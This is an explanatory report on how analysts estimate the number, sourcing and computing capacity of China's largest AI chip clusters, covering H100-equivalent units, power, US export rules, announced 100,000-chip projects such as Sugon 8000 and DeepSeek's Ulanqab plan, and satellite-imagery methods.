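# Counting China's AI chips: how outsiders estimate the size and sourcing of its largest computing clusters

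## What is being counted, and in what unit?

An AI computing cluster is a large group of specialised processors, wired together to train or run an AI model almost as one machine. The biggest sites hold hundreds of thousands of these processors, and Chinese companies are building data centres meant for 100,000 or more. Neither the Chinese government nor the companies publish reliable counts of how many they have installed. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues report in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that Chinese supercomputer announcements in the late 2010s and early 2020s frequently led to American sanctions, and that in 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the public ranking of supercomputers. Outsiders therefore estimate the number of installed processors from satellite images, company accounts, factory output, court cases and the volume of AI use.

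A correct chip count can still give a misleading picture of a data centre's computing capacity. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 113,000 AI chips in operation, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 440,000, based on adding up the chip numbers from the company's stock-market filing that appear in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Horinger therefore has about a quarter as many chips as Colossus 2, but it had only about 7% of the computing capacity in the summer of 2026. Colossus 2's capacity has since grown by a third on Epoch AI's latest figures, which reduces Horinger's to between 5 and 6% of it.

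### Chips, dies and memory

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910C are examples. A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A finished chip may contain more than one die, and the 910C has two.

Companies blur the difference between dies and chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell processors, but Epoch AI worked out that he was counting dies and that the number of chips was three million. Product names cause similar confusion. A GB200 is a module with two of Nvidia's B200 accelerators, so "50,000 GB200" read literally means 100,000 accelerators. Epoch AI warns in its methodology that people in the industry who write this usually mean 50,000 single B200s.

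A working accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit in the same package as the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it working. China is short of HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, so a count of Huawei's dies is weak evidence of how many accelerators were finished unless there was enough memory for them.

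### One building, one campus, one network

A data centre is one or more buildings with the power supply and cooling to run many computers. A campus is a site with several such buildings on adjoining land. A cluster is a set of accelerators on one network that can work together on a single job, and a data centre may hold one cluster, several or none. Huawei and others also build supernodes (Huawei calls them SuperPoDs), which are groups of accelerators, often hundreds, linked so closely that they act almost as one machine. A large cluster may contain many supernodes.

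Counting clusters requires a rule for where one ends and the next begins. Pilz and colleagues considered drawing the line around a building, a campus, a circle of a few miles, or any set of chips that can jointly train a large model, however far apart. The last definition is probably closest to what people care about, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained models across several campuses. But it requires details of the network that public reports almost never give, so Pilz and colleagues settled for the campus. Epoch AI's dataset of GPU clusters also uses a continuous campus, while its data-centre directory groups buildings that share an owner or operator and are less than about 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them.

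The choice of unit makes a large difference at Horinger. According to the timeline in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the first building began operating in June 2025, the second in May 2026 and the third in August 2026. The first building accounts for less than a quarter of the computing capacity now running on the campus, and the third for about half. An analyst who counts by building and one who counts by campus can therefore publish very different figures and both be right. A count by network could match either figure, depending on how the buildings are cabled together, and satellite images do not show the cables.

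Pilz and colleagues, who had Chinese speakers on the team, found that official Chinese statements often omit the type and number of chips. An announcement may give one total for a "computing zone" that includes several separate campuses. Some sources give only the number of server racks, which is hard to convert into a number of chips.

### The H100-equivalent

Because accelerators differ so much in strength, most of the estimates in this field use a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). It states computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, that is, on numbers stored in eight binary digits:

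H100e = (number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Each chip's peak speed is divided by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that figure, 3,958 trillion, on the assumption that the chip can skip some of the multiplications by zero (sparsity). Most real workloads do not allow this, so Epoch AI halves the number. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, peaks at 296 trillion operations per second, so it counts as about 0.15 of an H100.

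| Accelerator | H100e per chip | 100,000 chips amount to | Chips needed for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 15,000 H100e | 667,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.34 | 34,000 H100e | 294,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 76,000 H100e | 132,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | 250,000 H100e | 40,000 |

So "a cluster of 100,000 chips" can mean from 15,000 to 250,000 H100e. The H20 and 910B ratios are calculated from the paired chip and H100e totals in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and the 910C and B200 ratios come from Cottier and Bye.

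The two Nvidia ratios are more certain than the two for Huawei. Published ratings for different versions of the 910B range from 560 to 800 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so 100,000 of them equal between 28,000 and 40,000 H100e. Epoch AI found no published 8-bit rating for the 910C when it built its sales estimates, so it assumed double the 16-bit rating, or 1,500 to 1,600 trillion. The 0.76 in the table corresponds to the bottom of that range.

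Announced computing capacity also depends on the number format, which Chinese reports often leave out. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a site with "100 exaflops" (10²⁰ operations per second) could have about 50,000 H100e if the figure is for 8-bit numbers, or about 100,000 if it is for 16-bit. The unit also leaves out memory, networking and software. An H20 counts as less than a sixth of an H100, though ChinaTalk judges the H20 arguably the stronger of the two at serving a finished model to users.

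Estimates in H100e usually come with a 90% interval, the range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The interval can be wide, as it is for Horinger, where the central estimate is 81,000 H100e and the interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

### Power

Electricity is a second measure of size, and outsiders can often find it out more easily than the number of chips. IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the data centre's total power to its IT power. If a report gives 100 megawatts (MW) for a whole site, a PUE of 1.2 leaves 83 MW for computing and a PUE of 1.4 leaves 71 MW.

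Ordinary PUE is calculated from energy used over a period such as a year, and Google's averaged 1.09 in 2025. Epoch AI uses peak PUE, which is total capacity divided by IT capacity and should be slightly higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. By default, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the giant cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. The 1.4 figure may be slightly low, since Epoch AI itself cites a survey average of 1.44 for ordinary PUE at data centres of 30 MW and more.

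Power capacity is also an upper limit. Epoch AI estimates that data centres typically draw an average of 60 to 80% of it because of idle time and maintenance. "Utilisation" can mean either the share of chips that are busy or the share of peak arithmetic speed that busy chips achieve.

A megawatt also doesn't provide the same amount of computing everywhere. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has more IT power than the Stargate site at Abilene, Texas (1,037 MW against 824 MW), but a fifth less computing capacity, because the two use different chips. On Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 has nearly 1,200 H100e per megawatt of IT power, while Horinger has fewer than 500.

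### Which chips China could buy

A Chinese data centre may contain such a mixture of accelerators largely because of export rules written by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). ChinaTalk gives the sequence of these rules up to the spring of 2025.

- October 2022: BIS restricted accelerators that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the bandwidth of their links to other chips. This caught Nvidia's A100, until then legal to sell in China. Nvidia answered with the A800 and H800, which kept roughly the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100 and had slower links.
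- October 2023: BIS restricted the A800 and H800 as well and tightened the limits on arithmetic. Nvidia then designed the H20, slow at arithmetic but with generous memory bandwidth.
- April 2025: the US government stopped sales of the H20. Three months later it reversed course and assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
- 2026: Washington licenses the much stronger H200 for China and Beijing admits deliveries case by case, as James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August, while a rule in force since 19 November requires a licence for chips in data centres that give "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

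US regulators use their own unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. An H100 scores about 15,800. The November rule applies above a combined TPP of 12 million, according to *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026), a report on the Korean news site inews24. That equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than at the sites discussed here.

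### Four channels of supply

Chinese companies get computing capacity in four ways. They buy Chinese-designed accelerators, chiefly Huawei's, and legally import foreign ones. They also obtain restricted accelerators through smuggling, which includes diversion, or redirecting chips from a lawful buyer or destination to one that export controls bar. Finally, they use chips located outside China over a network, which is called remote access. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* gives the example of Megaspeed International, which built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

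The first three channels add to China's installed base, meaning all the accelerators in place in the country, busy or idle. Remote access adds to what Chinese companies can use but not to the installed base, so totals with and without it measure different things. The term "domestic" is also ambiguous. Epoch AI notes that until the United States tightened its controls, Huawei relied on dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and on imported HBM for its Ascend chips. An estimator has to decide whether to count those chips as Chinese production.

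Chips also take time to go from sale to operation, and Cottier and Bye allow four months for this at Horinger. In a fast-growing market, the number of chips sold to date will always exceed the number installed.

### Who makes the estimates

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has one database of chip sales and another of data centres. It publishes its formulas and many of its calculations, so others can check them and find weak assumptions.

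SemiAnalysis is a commercial research firm with deep knowledge of the semiconductor industry. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) says that the firm's China database covers more than 1,000 data-centre facilities and that published estimates of the country's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. That may well be right, though a firm that sells such data has a reason to stress how poor the free figures are. Investment banks and brokers such as Bernstein, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan forecast shipments for investors. They follow company accounts closely but do not publish the models behind their numbers, as Epoch AI complains in the case of the Chinese chip designer Cambricon.

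Other estimators take part in the policy debate. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, has tried to add up all four channels, and it wants the US government to make cloud companies identify their customers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024 with a Monte Carlo simulation, a method that draws each uncertain input at random many times to see how far the results spread. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's to argue openly against looser export controls. The US Commerce Department, which administers those controls, has put Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 accelerators, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. The department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, but a low number also makes the controls look effective.

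ChinaTalk takes its Huawei numbers from Epoch AI, which compiles them from outside analysts and trusts SemiAnalysis most on the 910C. When all three publish similar figures for that chip, they may be repeating a single estimate.

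## Which clusters of 100,000 or more chips have been announced, and how far has each got?

By early December 2026, Chinese companies had announced, or journalists had reported, at least seven clusters or sites of 100,000 chips or more. Only one, the Sugon 8000 supercomputer in Zhengzhou, is running at close to that size, and the number comes from its builder. Another, a very large building in Inner Mongolia, opened in August, but no chip count has been published for it. The others are product designs and plans. Huawei's Horinger campus differs because its figure of 113,000 chips is an outside estimate, not an announcement.

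### From a headline to a working cluster

Chinese reports speak of "100,000-card clusters", a card being an accelerator mounted on a circuit board. The phrase can refer to any of six stages:

1. A product that can scale: a manufacturer has designed a system and states the largest number of chips it could link.
2. A plan: companies have signed an agreement, or a local government has approved a project. Nobody need have ordered any chips.
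3. Construction: the site is visible to satellites and to passers-by.
4. A powered building: electricity and cooling work, and the halls can take equipment.
5. Installed chips: the accelerators are in their racks and switched on, perhaps only a fraction of the final number.
6. One job across all of them: the network and software let a single training run or simulation use the whole cluster.

Everlyn and colleagues find that Chinese builders routinely deliver a 100 MW facility in under 12 months, while export restrictions limit the supply of chips. A finished data hall in China is therefore weaker evidence of installed chips than it would be in a place where buildings and power were scarcer than chips. They estimate that China has completed over 24 gigawatts (GW) of data centres of all kinds, with about 20 GW more that have delivery dates and about another 30 GW that developers have only announced.

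Making installed chips work together on a single job is a separate engineering problem. In *Supernodes hold promise to break China's AI bottlenecks* (Cao, 2026), Chen Daliang, who runs the Shanghai computing provider Suanova, says people wrongly think that putting enough chips together makes a supernode. The food-delivery company Meituan says it has trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips, half the 100,000 reported in headlines.

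### Sugon 8000: running, with an unverified number

Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, announced on 10 July 2026 that its 100,000-card system was complete and in use, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *我国全国产十万卡AI超集群落成* (2026). China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), repeated the claim in August through the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻, in *首个全国产10万卡AI超集群投用 全国算力“一张网”加速成形* (2026). The system is in Zhengzhou, in central China, and uses chips from Hygon and other Chinese designers, according to a promotional text on the portal China.com (中华网), *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* (2026).

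Descriptions of its size vary. A People's Daily article, reprinted as Alwihda Info's *China Activates Its First Fully Domestic 100,000-Card AI Supercluster* (2026), gives 100,000 cards in the headline but "tens of thousands" where it explains how the machine works. Sugon displayed the hardware at a conference in October, and *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026) described a system "capable of supporting" more than 100,000 cards, wording that fits a product better than an installation. These differences may only reflect loose translation, but none of the accounts includes a count by anyone outside Sugon.

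One of the project's engineers told 央视新闻 that the machine's peak output in one second equals 200 years of calculation by all of humanity. Such comparisons usually assume one calculation per person per second. On that assumption, 8 billion people would do about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations in 200 years, so the machine would peak at about 50 exaflops, or 500 trillion operations per second for each of 100,000 cards. That would be about 25,000 H100e if the engineer meant 8-bit arithmetic and 50,000 if he meant 16-bit, but he didn't give the number format. The estimate is therefore rough, though it suggests the machine has well under 100,000 H100e.

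There is better evidence that people are using the system. According to the People's Daily article, it was full within its first week and handled an average of 150,000 jobs a day. If 100,000 cards were busy around the clock, they would supply 2.4 million card-hours a day, or 16 per job, which could be one card working for 16 hours. The average doesn't indicate how big the largest jobs are, but the system evidently serves much of the time as a shared facility for small ones.

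中华网 reported that in July only a little over 70 of the 300 or so applications adapted for the machine had scaled to 10,000 cards. Wang and Ma reported that more than 20 were running on the full system by October. If so, Sugon 8000 has reached the last stage, at least for scientific work. The ten applications that Sugon presented at the conference ranged from the properties of materials to simulations of celestial bodies, and the reported examples did not include training a large language model. Outsiders can compare only the machine's storage results with those of other systems. Its storage system came first in two categories of the IO500, an international benchmark that doesn't test the accelerators. An entry in the Top500 would test them.

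Sugon has also begun developing a second 100,000-card system with a Beijing institute for AI in science.

### DeepSeek's 160,000 chips: a reported plan

DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, has not announced a cluster, and nearly everything known about its plan comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources. In late July 2026 they described a new data centre of about 1 GW in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia 350 km northwest of Beijing, according to the Phoenix news portal (凤凰网) report *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026). DeepSeek wanted at least part of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028, and the choice of chip was unknown.

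In September, Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek planned to use at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT accelerators in the data center for inference (running finished models for users), not training. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) reports that neither company confirmed this and that Huawei might need more than a year to deliver. A shortage of advanced memory could limit total 950DT production in 2026 to the low hundreds of thousands, shared among all of Huawei's customers. DeepSeek had asked Chinese officials to press Huawei for faster delivery.

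The many articles that repeat the 160,000 figure add no independent support. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, even lists the size of the order and the chip model as undisclosed. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (August 2026) gives a more cautious account, based on its reporters' own sources. It says DeepSeek and the local authorities were talking but had not committed to the project, and that DeepSeek was renting a limited amount of equipment from local providers. The firmest evidence from DeepSeek itself is a job advertisement for people to help build a gigawatt-scale campus.

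By October, the plan was being reported as if the money were already being spent. The headline of 快科技's *北方小城化身中国最热AI工地！近3万建设工人 Deepseek梁文锋在此砸下400亿* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, says DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is pouring 40 billion yuan (about $6 billion) into Ulanqab. The article calculates that figure by multiplying the 160,000 chips by the latest reported price, which works out at about 250,000 yuan each.

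### What 160,000 chips would amount to

In the specification that Huawei published in September 2025, the Ascend 950DT performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes it about 0.5 H100e:

160,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 81,000 H100e

This equals the current central estimate for Horinger, although DeepSeek's site would have 40% more chips. The 950DT rates lower on this measure than the older Ascend 910C, but the measure doesn't count memory, and the 950DT has 144 gigabytes according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026).

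The power these chips would draw can only be estimated by analogy. At Horinger's ratio of computing capacity to IT power, 81,000 H100e would need a little over 160 MW. Scaling by the number of chips may be safer, since newer accelerators don't necessarily draw less power than older ones. Horinger uses about 1.4 kW of IT power per chip, including its share of servers and networking, and at that rate 160,000 chips would need about 230 MW. With a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the whole site would need between 195 and 320 MW.

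That is a fifth to a third of the reported gigawatt. To fill the site, DeepSeek would need roughly 500,000 to 800,000 such chips, which could be several times Huawei's total output of the 950DT in 2026. The two reported numbers are compatible if the 160,000 chips are only a first instalment, and TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes them as part of the eventual capacity. But the gigawatt figure is not a measure of the computing that DeepSeek is about to have.

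### Envision's million-chip building

Envision, a Chinese green-technology company, opened its Galaxy Campus in Ulanqab on 6 August 2026. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports the company's statement that the 120,000-square-metre facility can run a million chips in parallel and that the campus has a planned capacity of 2 GW. The facility has begun operating, but the million is the number of chips it could hold. Neither Global Times nor China Daily reports how many are inside, who made them or who is renting the space.

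Envision also promises at least a million petaflops, or one petaflops (1,000 trillion operations per second) per chip, which is the 8-bit rating of the Ascend 950DT. The company named no chip but may have had one of that class in mind. If so, a full building would have about 505,000 H100e. The planned power also fits, at 2 kW per chip for the whole site, which is at the top of the range estimated above for DeepSeek. The design is therefore coherent, but filling the building would take more accelerators than the roughly 800,000 that Huawei made in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

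### JD Cloud and Moore Threads

On 9 September 2026 the chip designer Moore Threads said it would build a cluster of 100,000 of its graphics processors (GPUs) with JD Cloud, the cloud business of the online retailer JD. TechNode's *JD Cloud plans 100,000-GPU computing cluster powered by Moore Threads* (2026) reports that the announcement was made at JD's annual technology conference. The cluster is meant for training and running AI models, including JD's own, and other companies will be able to rent capacity.

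Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026) reports the companies' statement but gives no site, completion date or GPU model. Without the model, nobody can convert the 100,000 GPUs into H100e. Moore Threads says it has already deployed clusters of up to tens of thousands of GPUs on one network, so the plan is a large step up from its claimed experience. Of the 100,000-chip plans that companies have announced themselves, this one has the least detail.

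### Huawei's SuperClusters

The largest announced chip counts are for product designs. At its Connect conference in September 2025, Huawei presented the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, which joins 64 Atlas 950 SuperPoDs. Each SuperPoD links up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips, so the full design has 524,288 chips, or about 265,000 H100e. Its planned successor, the Atlas 960 SuperCluster, would have more than a million Ascend 960 chips.

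Huawei first showed the smaller building block, the Atlas 950, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 (Li, 2026, *China AI compute race enters supernode era*). But the known installations of the 950DT are much smaller than the design. In September Huawei and the Shanghai arm of China Telecom opened a cluster with room for up to 1,024 of the chips, and in November another began operating in the southern port of Shantou, at a cost of 1 billion yuan (ServerNews, 2026, *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*). Even if the whole Shantou budget went on chips at 250,000 yuan each, it would buy only 4,000, about half of one SuperPoD. The larger SuperCluster can't be built until the Ascend 960 is available, and ServerNews puts the launch of the first 960 model in early 2027.

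The table shows where each project stood in early December 2026.

| Project and promoter | Date | Chip | Claimed number | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster (Huawei) | Sept 2025; supernode shown July 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 524,288 | Huawei; Li | Product design; far smaller systems in use |
| Atlas 960 SuperCluster (Huawei) | Sept 2025 | Ascend 960 | Over 1 million | Huawei | Product design; chip not yet on sale |
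| Sugon 8000, Zhengzhou (Sugon) | July 2026; hardware displayed Oct 2026 | Hygon and other Chinese chips | 100,000 | Xinhua; 央视新闻; Wang and Ma | Running; full-system jobs claimed; no outside count |
| Second Sugon system (Sugon and a Beijing institute) | July 2026 | Chinese, model not given | 100,000 | Xinhua | Development begun |
| Galaxy Campus, Ulanqab (Envision) | Aug 2026 | Not given | Up to 1 million | China Daily; Global Times | Building open; number of installed chips unknown |
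| Ulanqab data centre (DeepSeek) | July and Sept 2026 | Ascend 950DT | At least 160,000 | Channel Insider and TechNode, from Bloomberg | Reported plan, unconfirmed |
| JD Cloud cluster (JD Cloud and Moore Threads) | Sept 2026 | Moore Threads GPU | 100,000 | TechNode; Global Times | Announced plan; no site or date |

### The biggest buyers announce the least

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are missing from the table, though they buy far more computing than most of the companies in it. In April 2026, Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* relayed a report that the three had placed orders for Huawei's next chip totaling hundreds of thousands of units. Liu's original report, *DeepSeek's New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei*, linked the orders to the coming launch of DeepSeek's V4 model. The buyers may spread these chips over many sites.

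ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has particularly little reason to announce a site. It occupies about a fifth of the data-centre capacity delivered in China and rents nearly all of it, according to Everlyn and colleagues, and as a private company it doesn't publish the accounts required of listed companies. A very large ByteDance cluster could therefore be in a rented building without any news coverage. TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud Makes Its M890 AI Supernode Available in China* (2026) reports that in August Alibaba's cloud business began renting out supernodes built with its own M890 chip, starting in Ulanqab, but the announcement of this service gives no cluster size.

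The state telecom operators own a third of national data-centre capacity, but the clusters they discuss are about a tenth the size of a 100,000-chip cluster. In the summer of 2026, China Telecom opened one with 10,000 domestic accelerators at its site in the Greater Bay Area, around Hong Kong and Guangzhou. Its planning manager there said it would cut the training time of a trillion-parameter model from a year to about six months. Shenzhen has reported an Ascend cluster of the same size.

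For some other projects, developers give only the power capacity. Zhipu, another AI developer, is working on a 1 GW site that will use only Chinese chips, according to 凤凰网. Developers in Xinjiang and Qinghai planned to install 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, but across many data centres rather than in one cluster.

### Why Ulanqab?

In August 2026, Ulanqab signed 12 AI computing projects with planned investment of more than 130 billion yuan (about $19 billion). 快科技 lists the five with a disclosed capacity: 2 GW for VNET, 1.5 GW for Zhonglian Yungang, 1.3 GW for GLP, 1 GW for Chindata and 0.5 GW for Huayi Yunlian. They total 6.3 GW, equal to a quarter of the data-centre capacity that Everlyn and colleagues count in China. At Envision's figure of 2 kW per chip, that would power over 3 million accelerators.

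These agreements are at the planning stage, but construction is under way in the city. On 12 October the local high-tech zone had 22 computing projects in progress with nearly 30,000 workers, and evening traffic from the sites was jamming the town, according to a state newspaper cited by 快科技. The article doesn't say how many of the 22 were among those signed in August. Over a longer period, the city, which has under 2 million people, has contracted for more than 5 million standard racks in 89 projects, China Daily reports. Chinese statistics count a standard rack as 2.5 kW, so the contracted total is more than 12.5 GW, equal to about half the national fleet.

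Ulanqab's main attraction is cheap power. Data centres there pay about 0.35 to 0.38 yuan per kilowatt-hour for green electricity. A site drawing a steady gigawatt uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so saving 0.05 yuan on each would cut its annual bill by almost 440 million yuan. Envision says the area gets about two-thirds of its electricity from wind and sun. The city's average temperature is around 4°C, and outside air can help cool data centres for about ten months of the year.

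Other cold and windy places could offer much the same, but Ulanqab is also two hours from Beijing by high-speed train, so engineers can make the round trip in a day and data has a short way to travel. Distance is a serious handicap further west. Hanso (2025) reports in *More Than Meets the AI*, an analysis for an Estonian think tank, that data from Qingyang in Gansu province goes west to Lanzhou and then back through Xi'an before it reaches the east coast. Renting a private line of one gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan a month, three-quarters of the total cost for some computing tasks.

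In February 2022 Beijing launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a national programme to move computing for the crowded, expensive east to regions with spare land and energy. It named eight hubs containing ten data-centre clusters. Inner Mongolia is one of the hubs, and Horinger is its cluster. State telecom operators and private firms such as Huawei are among the largest investors, while central government funds and very long-term treasury bonds pay for the shared data infrastructure.

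Hanso notes that direct investment in the eight hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan by June 2024. Deals signed in Ulanqab in a single month are nominally worth three times that. The NDRC now cites an estimate of 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. One of its officials told CCTV News that most of this would be non-government money, so the hubs have to compete for private investors.

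### Who gains from a large number

Companies with something to sell use these announcements as marketing. Envision wants to build 5 GW of data centres in desert regions around the world by 2030 and needs tenants for the first of them. Huawei's individual chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so it has good reason to advertise how many it can connect. Moore Threads listed on the Shanghai stock exchange only in December 2025, and a customer for 100,000 chips is good news for its shareholders.

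Government policy also gives companies a reason to aim for 100,000 chips. On 7 September 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a five-year plan that calls for clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more cards and for wider use of domestic chips. JD Cloud and Moore Threads made their announcement two days later. They had surely been in talks before the plan was published, but a company that describes its project in the ministry's terms can expect a better reception from officials. DeepSeek's reported plan fits this pattern less well because the company has not publicized it, though news of a large order might still help it persuade Huawei to deliver faster.

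Local governments gain investment totals, construction jobs and progress towards official targets, though some of those targets seem unrealistic. Ningxia, another of the eight hubs, had reached 31 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic by the end of 2024, and the target for its Zhongwei cluster alone is 800 exaflops by 2027. That would be about 800,000 H100e, ten times the central estimate for Horinger. Hanso, who found the target in local government documents, thinks it looks unfeasible.

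Officials can also earn rewards for buildings that nobody needs. Hanso cites reporting that some exploited the rules to get subsidies, while struggling property investors put their money into data centres. A Beijing industry association found that only 34 to 41% of racks were in use in three western clusters (Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei), and that many western sites stored data instead of computing with it. These findings date from May 2025 and cover ordinary racks as well as AI ones, so they are a poor guide to current demand in Ulanqab. But they show that a local government can meet its construction goals while many racks go unused. Zhongwei has since changed its incentives and pays builders only once they have found customers and installed the equipment.

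## How do analysts get from a satellite image to a number of chips?

All the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat, and the equipment that removes this heat usually stands outdoors. An analyst can measure this equipment in a satellite image, work out how much power the computers inside could draw, and divide by the power one chip needs. The division is the weakest step because it depends on knowing which chips are in the building.

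Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the procedure for estimating chip numbers from satellite images and records some of the errors Epoch AI has made in using it.

### Finding the site

Most searches start from text. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, commercial databases, social media and its own older list of GPU clusters. For example, it first learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. After reading that some of them were in Madison County, its researchers searched images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. A search for one of Meta's sites in an Ohio business park also turned up Amazon and Microsoft sites.

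Satellite images are much less useful without such a lead. Krawec, an imagery analyst who contributed to Epoch AI's database, considers them poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, since even very large ones can look like any other industrial building (*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

The database still has large gaps. When Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented it in November 2025, it covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By August 2026 it covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia, according to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*. For 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of world capacity, with a 90% interval from 30 to 79%. That percentage would be uncertain even if Epoch AI had measured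 every site perfectly, because the world total comes from estimates of chip sales. Most of the sites are American, so the database's coverage of China's capacity could be quite different.

### Telling a data centre from a warehouse

From above, data halls and warehouses both look like big buildings with flat, pale roofs. To tell them apart, Epoch AI looks for a combination of three features. The first is cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, either on the roof or around the walls. The second is a row of backup generators beside the building, usually diesel and without fans. The third is a nearby substation. In the United States this is normally an open grey slab with electrical equipment on it, but in China it is often inside its own building and can be identified only by the cables coming out. According to Krawec, a large building surrounded only by trucks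 and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

It's harder to tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses doubt that satellites can do it. Epoch AI tries to tell them apart by how densely the cooling equipment is packed. Huawei's Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but the northern zone has far fewer cooling towers than the other two. AI servers tend to use more than ten times the industry average power for the same space, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the northern buildings were unlikely to contain powerful AI chips and left them out.

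A hall with hardly any cooling can't run tens of thousands of accelerators, but plenty of cooling doesn't prove that a hall has them, since it might be half empty or full of ordinary servers. For the Horinger campus, Cottier and Bye also had Huawei documents indicating that it uses supernodes designed mainly for training and running large models.

### Dating construction and operation

The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free and frequent images in which each pixel covers ten metres, which is enough to show when land was cleared and buildings appeared. To count the fans on a cooling unit, Epoch AI needs images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, which it buys from companies such as Airbus and Vantor. A recent image of this quality costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to Krawec, so analysts often have only a handful per site. *Alibaba Zhangbei*, Epoch AI's entry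 for an Alibaba campus northwest of Beijing, relies on two.

Construction follows much the same order everywhere: cleared ground, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, then cooling and electrical equipment. Krawec points out that images taken before the roof goes on may also show how the floor is laid out for racks, which could help analysts estimate capacity later.

A finished shell may contain no computers at all. To decide whether a building is running, Epoch AI looks for several visible signs:

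- Moving fans. A satellite's camera records different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a fan that turns in between leaves coloured "ghosts" in the image.
- Water vapour. A working evaporative cooling tower can have a small cloud above it, as one at Horinger did in March 2026.
- Melted snow. In December 2025 some of the chillers at Zhangbei had snow lying in their fan holes. Warm air from a running chiller would have melted it, so Epoch AI took these for idle and the clear ones for active.
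- Parked cars, which are weak evidence because builders drive to work too.

None of these is enough by itself. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* describes a building in the United States where a few fans showed the coloured traces while construction equipment was still on the site. Epoch AI counted the building's computing capacity as zero. Engineers have to test cooling equipment before relying on it, so a fan may be turning only as part of a test.

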